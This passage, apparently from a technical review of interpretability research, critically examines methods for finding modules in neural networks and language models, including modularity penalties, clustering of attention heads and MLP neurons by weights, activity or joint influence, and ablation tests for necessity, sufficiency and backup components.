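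Another network learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. It formed three parallel modules, and removing any one of them cut accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. Liu and colleagues compare this to a majority vote, but if each module were usually right on its own, the remaining two could still give the right answer. More probably, each module supplies part of the evidence, and only their sum gives the answer. In that case, all three are parts of one functional module, although the wiring diagram shows three separate ones.

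*Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle, 2025) applies a similar penalty to small networks that steer an agent through a grid. The networks developed one module for each axis of movement. In one module, for example, the horizontal positions of objects fed mainly into the choice between left and right. The researchers confirmed what the modules did by changing the modules' weights, which makes this one of the clearer links between structure and function. Strong penalties somewhat reduced the agents' success.

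These networks also provide a test for clustering programs, because their modules are easy to see. The standard Louvain algorithm wrongly split single modules into pieces that covered too few layers. Soligo and colleagues got better results by leaving out the input neurons at first and then merging neighbouring groups, guided partly by correlations between activations. A clustering program may therefore fail to find modules in an ordinary network even when they exist.

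### Penalising links between clusters

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, dispensed with positions and penalised links between clusters directly. They assign the neurons on both sides of a weight matrix to *k* groups and calculate the share of squared weight that stays within a group:

$$C = \frac{\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}^2\,\delta(u_i, v_j)}{\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}^2}.$$

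The last factor in the numerator is 1 if input neuron *i* and output neuron *j* have the same group number, and 0 otherwise. Training then rewards both a high *C* and good predictions. The team divided each layer into four equal blocks of neighbouring neurons because starting from computed clusters gave no lasting advantage.

The loss in performance varied. A small transformer learned modular addition perfectly with every component fully divided, and apparently used the same method as an ordinary one. A version of Google's Gemma trained on chemistry questions did worse with the penalty than without it.

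Golechha and colleagues switched off one module at a time, or all but one, to see what each could do. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, one module was both necessary and sufficient for recognising trucks. But when they divided an ordinary network into blocks in the same way, those blocks also specialised in particular classes, so the truck result alone does not show that the method succeeded. Neither the modular nor the ordinary version of Gemma had modules that specialised in particular kinds of chemistry question.

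The penalty made circuits smaller. For a given CIFAR-10 class, the circuit in an ordinary network had on average 61% more parameters than the one in a modular network. The penalised connections were only 0.37% of all parameters, so removing them can't alone explain the difference. Zhang's pruned models showed no such benefit, perhaps because pruning happens after training has organised the computation, while a penalty during training can change how the network organises it. Nainani (*Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2024) likewise reports that an automatic search found better and smaller circuits, in less time, in a network trained on digits with Liu and colleagues' method.

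Networks like these show that separate parts can do a task, and sometimes what is lost by separating them. They don't show that an ordinary network does it that way, because the penalty favors separation whether or not the task requires it. Developers could still use such training to build models that are easier to inspect, but it can't reveal the parts of a model already trained without it.

### Weight graphs of language models

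No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have applied the shuffle test to the weights of a current large language model. Golechha and colleagues came closest when they applied spectral clustering to an ordinary copy of Pythia-70m, a language model with 70 million parameters. They got a *C* of 0.60 with two groups, 0.24 with four and 0.12 with eight, while random groups of equal size would give 0.50, 0.25 and 0.125. After two rounds of training with the penalty, the scores were between 0.95 and 0.98.

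The ordinary model's low scores may be weak evidence about its structure. The published algorithm clusters the input neurons and the output neurons in separate runs and has no step for matching the group numbers between runs. If a matrix had two perfectly separate modules but the two runs numbered them in opposite orders, *C* would be 0 instead of 1. Unless the team matched the numbers in some other way, even a highly modular model could score close to chance.

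Transformers also pose a problem that the early image networks did not. In graphs like Zhang's, half or more of the links run to the individual numbers in the residual stream. Rotating the stream's coordinates and adjusting every weight matrix to match would leave the model's output the same, apart from complications in the normalisation steps, but it would change the strengths of the links and might change the clusters. Comparing what one neuron writes to the stream with what a later neuron reads avoids this problem, because rotation doesn't change how well the two match.

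Two other studies report modularity scores for language models. *The Dragon Hatchling* (2025) introduces a new architecture and reports that positive modularity appears in its weight matrices during training. This is weak evidence of modules, since random graphs can also have positive modularity. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) divides 133 of GPT-2's 144 attention heads into five communities with a *Q* of 0.283. Most repeated runs gave similar groups, which is a good sign, but the score is hard to interpret without the scores of comparable random graphs.

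## Clustering by activity in language models

A model's weights show which units could affect one another, but not which are active together on real text. To find out, researchers can run the model on many passages, record how active each unit is, and group units whose activity rises and falls together. This is clustering by upstream similarity, because it groups units that respond to the same things even if their effects differ.

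### Correlation from a shared input

Neuroscientists often use correlated activity to infer which parts of a brain interact. Mehler and Kording (2018), in *The lure of misleading causal statements in functional connectivity research*, argue that this inference usually fails. A third neuron can excite two others and make them active together, even if neither affects the other. *Initial validation for the estimation of resting-state fMRI effective connectivity* (2016) describes a simulation in which one brain region drives two others that have no link between them. In one version, the two driven regions correlated more strongly with each other than either did with the driver, probably because the driver's signal reaches both regions one step later, so they change together, after the driver.

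Mixing different conditions can even reverse a correlation. Suppose the activity of two attention heads is positively correlated within computer code and within prose, but one head is generally more active in code and the other in prose. When code and prose are mixed, the heads' activity may be negatively correlated. Mehler and Kording give a similar example with two neurons and two levels of attention.

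All the attention heads in a transformer layer read the same residual stream, and none can affect another head in that layer, so any correlation between their activity must come from this shared input. Such a correlation can show that two heads respond to the same things, but not that they exchange information or serve the same function.

*Transformer Connectomics*, which clusters attention heads, removes part of the shared input by regression. For each token, the researchers record the length of the residual stream, *r*, meaning the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. They fit a straight line that predicts each head's activity from *r*, subtract the prediction, and correlate what is left. For heads *i* and *j*, the result is the partial correlation

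$$\rho_{ij\cdot r} = \frac{\rho_{ij}-\rho_{ir}\,\rho_{jr}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{ir}^2)(1-\rho_{jr}^2)}},$$

where each ρ on the right is an ordinary correlation. Suppose both heads have a correlation of 0.8 with the length and 0.64 with each other. The numerator is 0.64 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0, so the length accounts for the whole correlation. If the heads' correlation with each other is 0.75, a partial correlation of 0.31 remains.

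The length is only one property of a stream that has 4,096 numbers in Llama-3.1-8B. Two heads that respond to French text stay correlated after the correction if French doesn't change the length. The formula also appears to use the length at the start of the network, before any layer has added to the stream, so it would miss most of what heads in later layers share. Heads in the same layer did remain strongly correlated. Mehler and Kording point out that correcting for measured shared causes leaves the unmeasured ones in place.

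The correction is modelled on global signal regression in brain imaging, which subtracts from each point's signal the part that follows the whole-brain average. Murphy and Fox had earlier given opposite advice on this method. In *Towards a consensus regarding global signal regression* (2017), they agree that it can remove the effects of breathing and head movement, but that the average also contains real neural activity. The subtraction forces each point's links to the rest of the brain to average about zero, so some links become negative even if none were before.

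*Transformer Connectomics* gives this side effect as a reason for setting all negative correlations to zero before clustering. The reason is weaker in a transformer because the length of the stream isn't an average of the heads' activity, and subtracting it therefore doesn't force the correlations to average zero. Some of the discarded correlations may be real, for example those between heads that are active on different kinds of token.

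### Attention heads in place of brain regions

An attention head chooses which tokens to read by comparing a query from the current token with a key from each token up to that point. It then adds up the values of the chosen tokens and writes the result to the stream. Four weight matrices produce the queries, keys, values and output. *Transformer Connectomics* combines them into two for each head: *W*_OV, which describes what the head copies into the stream, and *W*_QK, which describes how it chooses tokens. The structural link from head *A* to a head *B* in a later layer is

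$$\mathrm{SC}(A\to B)=\lVert W_{OV}^{A}W_{QK}^{B}\rVert+\lVert W_{OV}^{A}(W_{QK}^{B})^{\top}\rVert+\lVert W_{OV}^{A}W_{OV}^{B}\rVert.$$

The three terms measure how strongly *A*'s output could affect *B*'s queries, keys and values. The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. If *A* writes only in directions that *B* doesn't read from, all three terms are zero. Rotating the stream's coordinates doesn't change the measure. The measure isn't adjusted for weight size, though, so a head with large weights gets strong links to many others.

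To define the functional links, the researchers measured the length of the vector each head adds to the stream at each token, then correlated these lengths across tokens. Two heads therefore count as similar if they add long vectors at the same tokens, even if those vectors point in opposite directions. The researchers then used the Louvain algorithm to search for communities in the graph of positive correlations.

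Llama-3.1-8B is a convenient test because each set of four heads shares the same key and value weights. Before collecting any data from the model, the researchers predicted that heads in the same set would be more alike. They then ran the model on about 50,000 tokens. After the correction for stream length, the average size of the correlation was 0.360 between heads in the same set and 0.176 between heads in the same layer but different sets.

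The communities also partly matched the sets. The researchers measured this by purity, the average share of a set's heads that fall in the same community. Purity was 0.795, or about 3.2 of a set's four heads, compared with 0.685, or about 2.7 heads, when they shuffled the heads within each layer. The shuffled scores varied too little for chance to explain the gap.

This shows that the method can detect a known structure, but one that is easy to detect. The four heads in a set read the same values, so a token with large values tends to make all four outputs large. The designers built in this shared input, and the model's published architecture shows which heads form each set.

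### Why the highest *Q* favours coarse groups

*Transformer Connectomics* describes trying 16 values of the resolution parameter γ, from 0.5 to 2, and keeping the grouping with the highest *Q*. This rule favours large groups.

Weir, Emmons and colleagues (2017), in *Post-Processing Partitions to Identify Domains of Modularity Optimization*, show that the score of any fixed grouping is a straight line,

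$$Q(\gamma) = a - \gamma p,$$

where *a* is the share of link weight inside the groups and *p* the share expected by chance. Since *p* is positive, *Q* falls as γ rises, even though the groups stay the same. The best available score falls too, because whichever grouping wins at a high γ would score even better at a lower one. A perfect search would therefore always select the lowest γ on the list, which is the setting that favours the largest groups.

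This can go wrong in the example of two trios of friends joined by one friendship. Treating the trios as separate groups gives a *Q* of 0.857 − 0.5γ, while putting all six people in one group gives 1 − γ.

| γ | *Q*, two trios | *Q*, one group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.14 | −1 |

The two trios have the highest *Q* in three of the four rows, but the single group at 0.25 has the highest *Q* in the whole table. Someone who tried these four values and kept the highest *Q* would conclude that the network has no parts.

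It is unclear whether this bias affected the published results. The paper reports a *Q* of 0.176 for GPT-2 Small, but at γ = 0.5, putting all the heads in one group would score 0.5, so the researchers can't have followed the rule exactly as they describe it. They may have compared the groupings by ordinary *Q* (γ = 1). That would remove the bias, but it would make the other 15 settings nearly pointless, since a search at γ = 1 already looks for the highest ordinary *Q*.

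If the bias had an effect, it would have raised purity. Merging two communities never separates heads that were together, so purity can only rise or stay the same. Purity reaches 1 when all heads are in one community, whatever the labels. If heads fall at random into equally large communities, the expected purity of a set of four is 0.53 with four communities and 0.69 with two. The chance level of 0.685 in Llama is close to the value expected if the heads of each layer were split evenly between two communities.

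The comparison with shuffled heads is still fair, because it uses the same communities as the real score. But a purity of 0.8 is hard to interpret without the chance level for those communities, and comparing the purity of two groupings can be misleading if one is coarser.

Weir and colleagues list several better ways to choose γ, such as looking for a range where the number of communities stays constant, or comparing the best *Q* at each γ with the best *Q* in randomised networks. Their own method finds the range of γ over which each grouping has the highest *Q*, and favours groupings with a wide range. The two trios are the best division from about 0.29 to 2.33, which is a good reason to prefer them. Shilov and colleagues avoid choosing a single value by pooling the groups from six settings, then testing the groups by removing them.

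### Recovering a known circuit

A harder test used GPT-2 Small, which has 144 attention heads. Other researchers had found 26 heads that help it complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". They intervened on these heads to sort them into seven roles, including finding the repeated name and copying the other one.

*Transformer Connectomics* clustered all 144 heads by their activity on 100,000 tokens of ordinary text, without using this task. It then compared the communities, *C*, with the seven roles, *Y*, using only the 26 heads:

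$$\mathrm{NMI} = \frac{2\,I(C;Y)}{H(C)+H(Y)}.$$

This score is a symmetric version of the one Mehta and colleagues used to compare groupings of fly neurons. It is 1 only if the two groupings are identical and, unlike purity, it is 0 if all heads are in one community.

| Comparison | NMI | Purity |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model, uncorrected activity | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| Trained model, corrected for stream length | 0.37 | 0.81 |
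| Trained model, roles shuffled among the 26 heads | about 0.17 | about 0.66 |
| Model with random weights | 0.05 | 0.70 |

The agreement is well above chance, and comparison with the model with random weights shows that it comes from training. The communities in the random-weight model carry almost no information about the roles, yet their purity of 0.70 is higher than the purity for shuffled roles in the trained model. Purity therefore needs to be compared with a chance level from the same model.

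Depth may explain much of the agreement. Heads with the same role are usually in the same or nearby layers, and activity is most strongly correlated within layers. Communities that follow the layers will therefore partly match the roles, even if they carry no information about what the heads do. Shuffling the roles among all 26 heads doesn't control for this, because it moves roles between layers.

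The problem appears serious. Based on the published list of heads, splitting the 12 layers into three equal blocks, without recording any activity, would give an NMI of 0.57 and a purity of 0.88, both higher than the scores from activity. To show that activity reveals more than depth, the researchers would have to shuffle roles only between heads at similar depths, or beat a grouping based on depth alone.

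The study also measured the correlation between the strengths of structural and functional links over all pairs of heads in different layers. In Llama this was 0.075, so the structural links account for less than 1% of the variation in the functional ones. The correlation was 0.17 in the first third of the layers and 0.01 in the last third. In GPT-2 Small it was −0.03 overall but 0.20 within both the middle and the last third. In Pythia-160M, which has the same size and shape as GPT-2 Small, it was about zero overall but 0.40 in the first third.

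These correlations are far below those in the fly brain, where wiring and activity correlated at about 0.5 even with 10,000 regions. Part of the reason may be that the structural measure covers everything a head could pass on, while the functional one covers only how much it writes. Clustering heads by weights would therefore probably give different groups from clustering them by activity. *Transformer Connectomics* presents its communities as hypotheses for later tests. It leaves out the MLP layers and does not include experiments that switch off a community.

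### Sorting neurons and texts together

In *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) clustered MLP neurons from all layers of three Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. They sorted neurons and texts at the same time, so each module consists of a set of neurons and a set of texts on which those neurons are unusually active.

The team used 8,400 texts from seven categories: coding, mathematics, linguistics, knowledge, translation, ethics and writing. They set aside 1,400 texts for testing. For every neuron and text, they averaged the size of the neuron's activation over the text's tokens. They then rescaled each neuron's averages to show how far each one lies above or below that neuron's normal level.

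The program looks for *K* modules that maximise the product of two quantities. The first is the average activity over all pairs of a neuron and a text in the same module:

$$\xi = \frac{\sum_k \sum_{i\in U_k,\,j\in S_k} A_{ij}}{\sum_k |U_k|\,|S_k|},$$

where *U*ₖ and *S*ₖ are the neurons and texts of module *k*, and *A*ᵢⱼ is the rescaled activity of neuron *i* on text *j*. On its own, this quantity can favour one very large module and many tiny ones. The second quantity, the balance score, discourages that:

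$$B = \frac{K}{\sum_k \frac{1}{|U_k|\,|S_k|}}.$$

Suppose we divide four neurons and four texts into two modules. If each module has two neurons and two texts, *B* is 2/(1/4 + 1/4) = 4. If one module has one neuron and one text and the other has three of each, *B* is 2/(1 + 1/9) = 1.8. The uneven division scores higher only if its average activity is at least 2.2 times as high.

The search alternates between neurons and texts:

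1. It starts from a rough grouping, for example one made by *k*-means.
2. It keeps the texts fixed and moves each neuron in turn to the module that gives the highest product.
3. It keeps the neurons fixed and does the same for each text.
4. It repeats both steps until nothing moves.

Yu and colleagues compared the program with five standard clustering methods. The table gives their results for the largest model, divided into ten modules. The last column gives the results of a separate test, in which a simple classifier had to predict a text's category from ten numbers, the average activity of each module's neurons on that text.

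| Method | Average activity ξ | Balance *B* (millions) | Product (millions) | Category predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | 0.702 | 35.9 | 25.2 | 75.4% |
| Spectral co-clustering | 0.522 | 32.3 | 16.9 | 64.9% |
| *k*-means | 0.639 | 20.6 | 13.1 | 70.7% |
| Mini-batch *k*-means | 0.624 | 20.1 | 12.5 | 73.4% |
| Agglomerative clustering | 0.518 | 18.8 | 9.8 | 73.0% |
| Spectral clustering | 0.384 | 3.4 | 1.3 | 61.4% |

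The new program has by far the highest product, but the other methods weren't designed to maximise it. Most of its lead over *k*-means comes from balance, which is 74% higher, while average activity is only 10% higher. Nothing suggests that a model's functions use equal numbers of neurons, so better balance isn't evidence of better modules. Even random data would give a positive ξ, because the program puts each neuron with texts on which it happens to be active. Yu and colleagues give no scores for shuffled data.

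The category test is more informative, because the program wasn't given the categories. It predicted them better than every other method in all three models, but the lead was modest. In the largest model, it led the best alternative by 1.6 to 7.5 percentage points, depending on the number of modules and the type of classifier. Spectral co-clustering ranked second on the product but next to last at predicting the categories, so a higher product doesn't reliably mean better predictions.

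The test also doesn't compare the modules with random groups of neurons, so it is hard to tell how much the modules contribute. The averages of ten random groups might also predict the category well above the 14% expected from guessing, because code, Chinese text and fiction differ in many obvious ways.

To label each module, Yu and colleagues gave a language model the texts that activated it most and asked what they had in common. Some of the labels sound like functions, such as algorithmic programming, but others describe only the input, such as "short, direct queries" and text in languages other than English. This is to be expected, because neurons that respond to the same kind of text are grouped together. For example, a neuron that detects indentation and one that detects semicolons are both active on code, so they go into the same module even if the model uses them for unrelated purposes.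 Averaging activity over whole texts makes such groupings more likely, because the two neurons don't have to be active on the same token.

The modules' distribution across layers is more suggestive. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the neurons for short queries were concentrated in the first few layers, and those for algorithmic programming peaked at layer 23. A module for non-English text had many neurons in early and late layers but few in between. Yu and colleagues note that this fits an earlier proposal that models translate other languages into an English-like form, process that, and translate back. They also report that large modules at *K* = 10 correspond to more specialised ones at *K* = 20. For example, programming splits into debugging and system programming. They base this correspondence on the labels and on plots of the neurons, which are weaker evidence than a count of how many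 neurons stayed together.

Yu and colleagues call the groups function modules but did not switch any of them off. Their "downstream tasks" are the category test. In *Inner Information Analysis Algorithm for Deep Neural Network Based on Community*, Lan, Xiao and colleagues (2025) switched off one group of units in the first layer of a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Accuracy on the digit 3 fell by about 33%, and accuracy on 1 and 2 also fell. Until someone does the same with the Qwen modules, they are best described as groups of neurons that respond to similar texts.

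### Linking blocks of weights to skills

Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, grouped much larger units by the tasks that depend on them. Each unit is a whole weight matrix, such as the one that produces the queries in one layer. Each layer has seven of these matrices, four for attention and three for the MLP. The models studied were Llama 2, its chat version and Vicuna, which are related and have about 7 billion parameters each.

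The team began with 174 sets of multiple-choice questions and a list of 53 cognitive skills, such as planning, reading and empathy. They asked GPT-3.5 which skills each question requires. For each question set, they then pruned the model, removing the weights that seemed to matter least for those questions. The importance of a block for a question set is

$$w = (1 - |\Delta\mathrm{acc}|)\times(\text{share of the block's weights that remain}),$$

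where Δacc is the change in accuracy after pruning. If accuracy falls from 60% to 50% and a block keeps 80% of its weights, its importance is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

Bhandari and colleagues multiplied these values by how often each question set requires each skill, then added up the results over all the sets to get the strength of the link between each skill and each block. Two blocks are strongly linked if they matter for the same skills, and two skills are strongly linked if they depend on the same blocks. The researchers then searched the network of blocks and the network of skills for communities. For the blocks, they ran the Louvain algorithm 100 times and combined the results, which makes the groups less dependent on chance than a single run.

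The communities of skills did not match the categories psychologists use. The researchers had divided the 53 skills into memory and attention, executive function, language, and social cognition. The adjusted NMI between these categories and the communities was between −0.05 and 0.10, where 0 is the level expected by chance.

The communities of blocks differed in their mix of skills, according to a statistical test. But some difference was almost guaranteed, because Bhandari and colleagues had linked the blocks through their skills.

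The mismatch with human categories is weak evidence against functional modules, because a model could have well-separated parts that don't correspond to categories devised for people. The skill labels are also GPT-3.5's guesses, and they include kinds of memory, such as memory for sounds, that a written question can hardly test. The measurements are too coarse to detect specialised neurons, since each block serves thousands of neurons. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* found clear differences between domains by disabling just 0.1% of neurons at a time.

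Bhandari and colleagues also tested whether the communities are useful for training. They matched each community with question sets that require a similar mix of skills, then trained only the community's blocks on those questions. For comparison, they trained either the same number of randomly chosen blocks or all the blocks. Training all the blocks gave the highest accuracy. Training the community changed its weights more than the other two options did, but gave no clear accuracy advantage over training the random blocks.

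The researchers conclude that knowledge in these models is distributed rather than strictly modular. The comparison is too narrow to establish this. Each random block was of the same type as the community block it replaced and only one or two layers away, so it may have done a similar job. Training also can't show which blocks a skill depends on, since a block that contributed nothing to a task before training may learn to contribute.

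## Clustering by joint influence and testing the groups by removal

Neurons that are active on the same texts may affect the output in unrelated ways, and Yu and colleagues did not switch off any of the groups they found. Shilov, Fel and colleagues instead linked neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that repeatedly influence the same predictions, then removed each resulting group to see what changed. They did not choose a behaviour for each group in advance, although about 5% of their prompts came from sources picked for behaviours that small groups of neurons were known to handle.

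### Linking neurons that influence the same predictions

The team ran the model on ten million prompts, half of them from educational web pages and the rest from Wikipedia and mathematical texts. They looked only at the last token of each prompt, where the model predicts what comes next, and gave neuron *j* the score

$$a_j = \left|\,h_j\,\frac{\partial \log p(\hat y)}{\partial h_j}\right|,$$

where *h*ⱼ is the neuron's activation and *p*(*ŷ*) the probability of the token that the model considers most likely. The product of activation and gradient estimates how much the log probability would change if the activation fell to zero. A neuron with an activation of 2 and a gradient of 0.3 scores 0.6. A very active neuron scores almost nothing if the prediction doesn't depend on it. Because of the absolute value, a neuron that works against the prediction can score as high as one that supports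 it.

To check the scores, the researchers used 28 neurons in layer 18 that others had linked to addition. On addition prompts, 17 of the 28 were among the 40 highest-scoring of the layer's 14,336 neurons. On questions about weekdays, 14 of the 15 relevant neurons ranked in the top 40.

For each prompt, the team kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each of the first 30 layers, or 150 neurons. They left out the last two layers because influence there seemed to be spread over more neurons. They counted how often each pair of neurons were kept for the same prompt. Raw counts would link frequently kept neurons to almost every other neuron, much as large groups attracted links in the fly study. The weight of a link is therefore a *z*-score, the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds the count expected from the two neurons' frequencies.

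Suppose two neurons each make the list on 10,000 of the ten million prompts. If they were unrelated, they would appear together about 10 times, with a standard deviation of about 3. The team required a *z*-score of at least 8, which this pair reaches at about 36 joint appearances. Two neurons that each make the list on a million prompts would appear together about 100,000 times by chance, and an excess of only 2.5% would link them. The correction also doesn't remove links that come from a shared topic. Two neurons that both matter in French text will appear together unusually often, even if they do different things.

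The researchers divided the graph with the Leiden algorithm, a successor to Louvain that guarantees well-connected groups. It looks for the division with the highest value of

$$H = \sum_{i<j}\,(z_{ij}-\gamma)\,\delta(c_i,c_j),$$

where *z*ᵢⱼ is the weight of the link (0 if there is none) and the last factor is 1 if the two neurons are in the same group. Suppose a neuron has links of 100, 100, 90 and 0 to the four members of a group. Joining the group adds 290 − 4γ to the total. The neuron joins at γ = 64, where this is 34, and stays out at γ = 128, where it is −222.

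No single value of γ suited every behaviour, so the team pooled the groups from six values. They discarded groups of more than 128 neurons and set aside 17 "always on" neurons, each of which was among the top five in its layer on more than 20% of prompts. Neurons that influence so many predictions are little help in identifying any particular function.

### Three tests by removal

The researchers tested the groups on another ten million prompts. In the formulas below, *C* is a group, *S* is a set of layers that contain some of its members, and *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, as before. The intact model's prediction is *p*, and each remaining symbol is the prediction after the researchers zeroed certain neurons in *S*.

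$$\mathrm{Nec} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p^{-C_S}), \quad \mathrm{Suff} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p^{C|S}), \quad \mathrm{LayerNec} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p^{-S}).$$

| Test | MLP neurons set to zero in the layers *S* | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | The group | At least 0.7 |
| Sufficiency | All except the group and the always-on neurons | At most 0.2 |
| Layer necessity | All except the always-on neurons | At least 0.7 |

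If the intact model was certain of one token, a divergence of 0.2 means the token's probability has fallen to 82%, and a divergence of 0.7 means it has fallen to 50%.

A group can pass the necessity test while being only one part of a much larger mechanism. The sufficiency test rules that out, but any group, even an empty one, passes it on a prompt where the layers in *S* contribute nothing. The layer necessity test excludes such prompts.

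Layer necessity is needed as well as necessity and sufficiency, because a group that only cancels its neighbours can pass the other two tests. Suppose the other neurons in *S* add 3 to the score of an unsuitable word and the group subtracts 3. Removing the group raises the word's score and changes the prediction, so the group is necessary. Keeping only the group makes the unsuitable word even less likely, which barely changes the prediction, so the group is also sufficient. But zeroing everything in *S* leaves the word's score where it was, so the layers contributed nothing overall and the layer test correctly rejects the group.

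The team counted a group as passing even if it passed in only some of its layers. They tried every run of consecutive entries in the group's list of layers, so a group in six layers had 21 chances to pass on each prompt. This is reasonable because a group may matter in different layers on different prompts, but the extra chances make a comparison with random groups essential.

In their study of verb agreement, Arora and colleagues used a related pair of measures. Their faithfulness corresponds to sufficiency. Their second measure, completeness, is

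$$\text{completeness} = \frac{m(\bar C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)},$$

where *m*(*C̄*) is the model's preference for the right verb when only the circuit is disabled. A perfect circuit scores 0, because disabling it does as much damage as disabling every neuron. This is more demanding than Shilov and colleagues' necessity test, which only asks for a large change.

Arora and colleagues disabled neurons by fixing them at their average activation, partly because a neuron may rarely be at zero in normal use. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) studied neurons that help a model judge whether a statement is true, and measured every intervention against the neuron's activations on a true statement and its false counterpart. If these are 4 and 2, setting the activation to zero on the true statement pushes the neuron past its value for "false", which does more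 than remove the signal for "true". On the false statement, zeroing moves the neuron further from "true" and so exaggerates the existing signal. If the activations were 1 and −1 instead, zero would be exactly neutral. Setting activations to zero can therefore be a much stronger intervention for some neurons than for others.

### Six neurons for words that follow "an"

The group that promotes words beginning with a vowel after "an" passed all three tests on 20,339 held-out prompts, 99.7% of which ended in the article "an". So the group rarely passes where its supposed function isn't needed. To find out how often the group matters where that function is needed, the team randomly chose 8,000 prompts ending in "an" and tested the group's six members in layers 2 to 14, each in a different layer. The median divergence was 4.99 with those six removed, and 0.053 when only those six and four always-on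 neurons were kept.

After "Diagnostic services play an", for example, the intact model predicts "essential". Without the six neurons, it predicts "crucial", which fits the meaning but needs "a". Removing them has little effect on a few prompts, such as "to give you an", where the set phrase is probably enough to produce "example".

Zeroing all the neurons in the six layers except the four always-on ones gave a median divergence of 3.15, less than zeroing the six neurons alone. A likely reason is that the six normally suppress words that begin with a consonant, and when only they are zeroed, the other neurons still promote words that fit the meaning, whatever their first letter.

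Zeroing six random neurons barely affected most predictions, but most neurons are nearly inactive on any given prompt, so zeroing a random one usually changes little. Six neurons that are often influential on other prompts would have been a fairer comparison.

The researchers also tested all 64 combinations of the six neurons on 100 prompts where the group passes. In each case, they zeroed the other MLP neurons in the six layers, except the always-on ones.

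| Members kept | Mean divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| All except those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| All except those in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| Only those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Only those in layers 5 and 12 | about 0.2 |
| Only the one in layer 14 | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 produces most of the group's effect on its own, yet removing it from the full group makes almost no difference. Shilov and colleagues call this redundant voting because the group's members contribute unequally to the same result and can partly replace one another.

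A group can be necessary even when each member is dispensable on its own, but it can also depend on one critical neuron. In a group of seven neurons that copies names from earlier in the text, removing one neuron in layer 23 raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

### Why removing units one at a time can mislead

Neurons can vote redundantly without reacting when others fail. Suppose three neurons each add 3 to the score of "essential", which would otherwise be 3 points behind "crucial". If these two words are the only candidates, the probability of "essential" is 1/(1 + *e*^(−lead)), where the lead is its score minus the score of "crucial".

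| Neurons removed | Lead of "essential" | Probability of "essential" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 99.8% |
| 1 | 3 | 95% |
| 2 | 0 | 50% |
| 3 | −3 | 5% |

Removing any one neuron lowers the probability by less than 5 percentage points, so an investigator who tested them separately might dismiss all three. Removing all three together lowers it by 95 points. Their contributions add up, but the probability starts so high that removing one neuron barely lowers it.

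Gradient-based scores have the same weakness. When the lead is 6, each neuron scores only 0.007, though removing all three lowers the log probability by 3. But here the certainty shrinks every neuron's score by the same factor, so their order doesn't change. Shilov and colleagues largely avoid this problem by keeping the top five neurons in each layer instead of those above a fixed score.

Ranking doesn't help with a unit that has no effect until another one fails. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, studied such backups in the GPT-2 Small circuit that completes sentences about Mary and John. Three attention heads copy the right name to the output. In the intact model, the right name leads the wrong one by 2.57. Removing the three heads reduces that lead by only 0.28, because eight backup heads take over much of the copying. Removing the backups as well does 1.9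 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects.

Gong and colleagues prove that activations, gradients and single removals in the intact model can't always distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant unit. Both may score zero on everything. Their remedy is to remove a known set *S* and measure how much the effect of removing each other unit *u* grows:

$$\mathrm{comp}_u(S) = \mathcal E(u \mid S\text{ removed}) - \mathcal E(u).$$

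If removing a backup changes the output by 0 in the intact model and by 2 without *S*, the backup scores 2, while an irrelevant head scores 0. This score ranked a documented backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. With other sets of three heads removed, which did similar damage, the figure was about 40%, so the backups are specific to the heads they replace.

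Ahmad and colleagues argue that much apparent repair comes from units that were active all along. Suppose one neuron adds 4 to the score of the right answer, and a later neuron, which reads its output, subtracts a quarter of that amount. Together they add 3. Without the first neuron, the later one subtracts nothing, so the score falls by 3 instead of 4. The later neuron's contribution has risen from −1 to 0, which looks like a repair, though the neuron follows the same rule as before. In four models, Ahmad and colleagues found 68 neurons and similar components whose contributions change almost linearly with the main signal, and 52 of these oppose it. The team chose candidates by the words these components promote or suppress, so the proportion may not hold for neurons in general.

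A dormant part of a mechanism won't appear in the graph, and the rest may fail the necessity test because the dormant part takes over when the rest is removed. A neuron that opposes the main signal may well appear, because the absolute value in the score ignores the direction of its influence. It could then end up in the same group as the neurons it works against.

### How often the groups explain a prediction

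On 10.3% of held-out prompts, at least one group passed all three tests in at least one layer. The share fell to 8.7% when a single group had to pass in four or more layers, and to 3.3% with twelve or more. Groups of at most 16 neurons were enough to explain at least one layer on 6.7% of prompts.

Even when a prompt counts as explained, the explanation is partial, because the group accounts only for what the MLP neurons in certain layers contribute. If a whole prediction needs as many neurons as inneratom-ai reports for large models, groups of up to 128 neurons could explain only part of it.

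As a random baseline, the team shuffled neurons between groups within each layer. This preserves each group's size and layers and each neuron's frequency, which makes it a much better control than drawing neurons at random. In a smaller run that used one million prompts for discovery, the shuffled groups covered 2.9% and the real ones 9.9%. Some shuffled groups probably pass because they happen to contain one neuron that can do most of a job alone, like the one in layer 14.

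The same run compared eight ways of scoring neurons. The table gives the coverage of the first 10,000 groups.

| Score used to choose the neurons | Prompts covered |
|---|---|
| Activation × gradient, for the model's top token | 9.94% |
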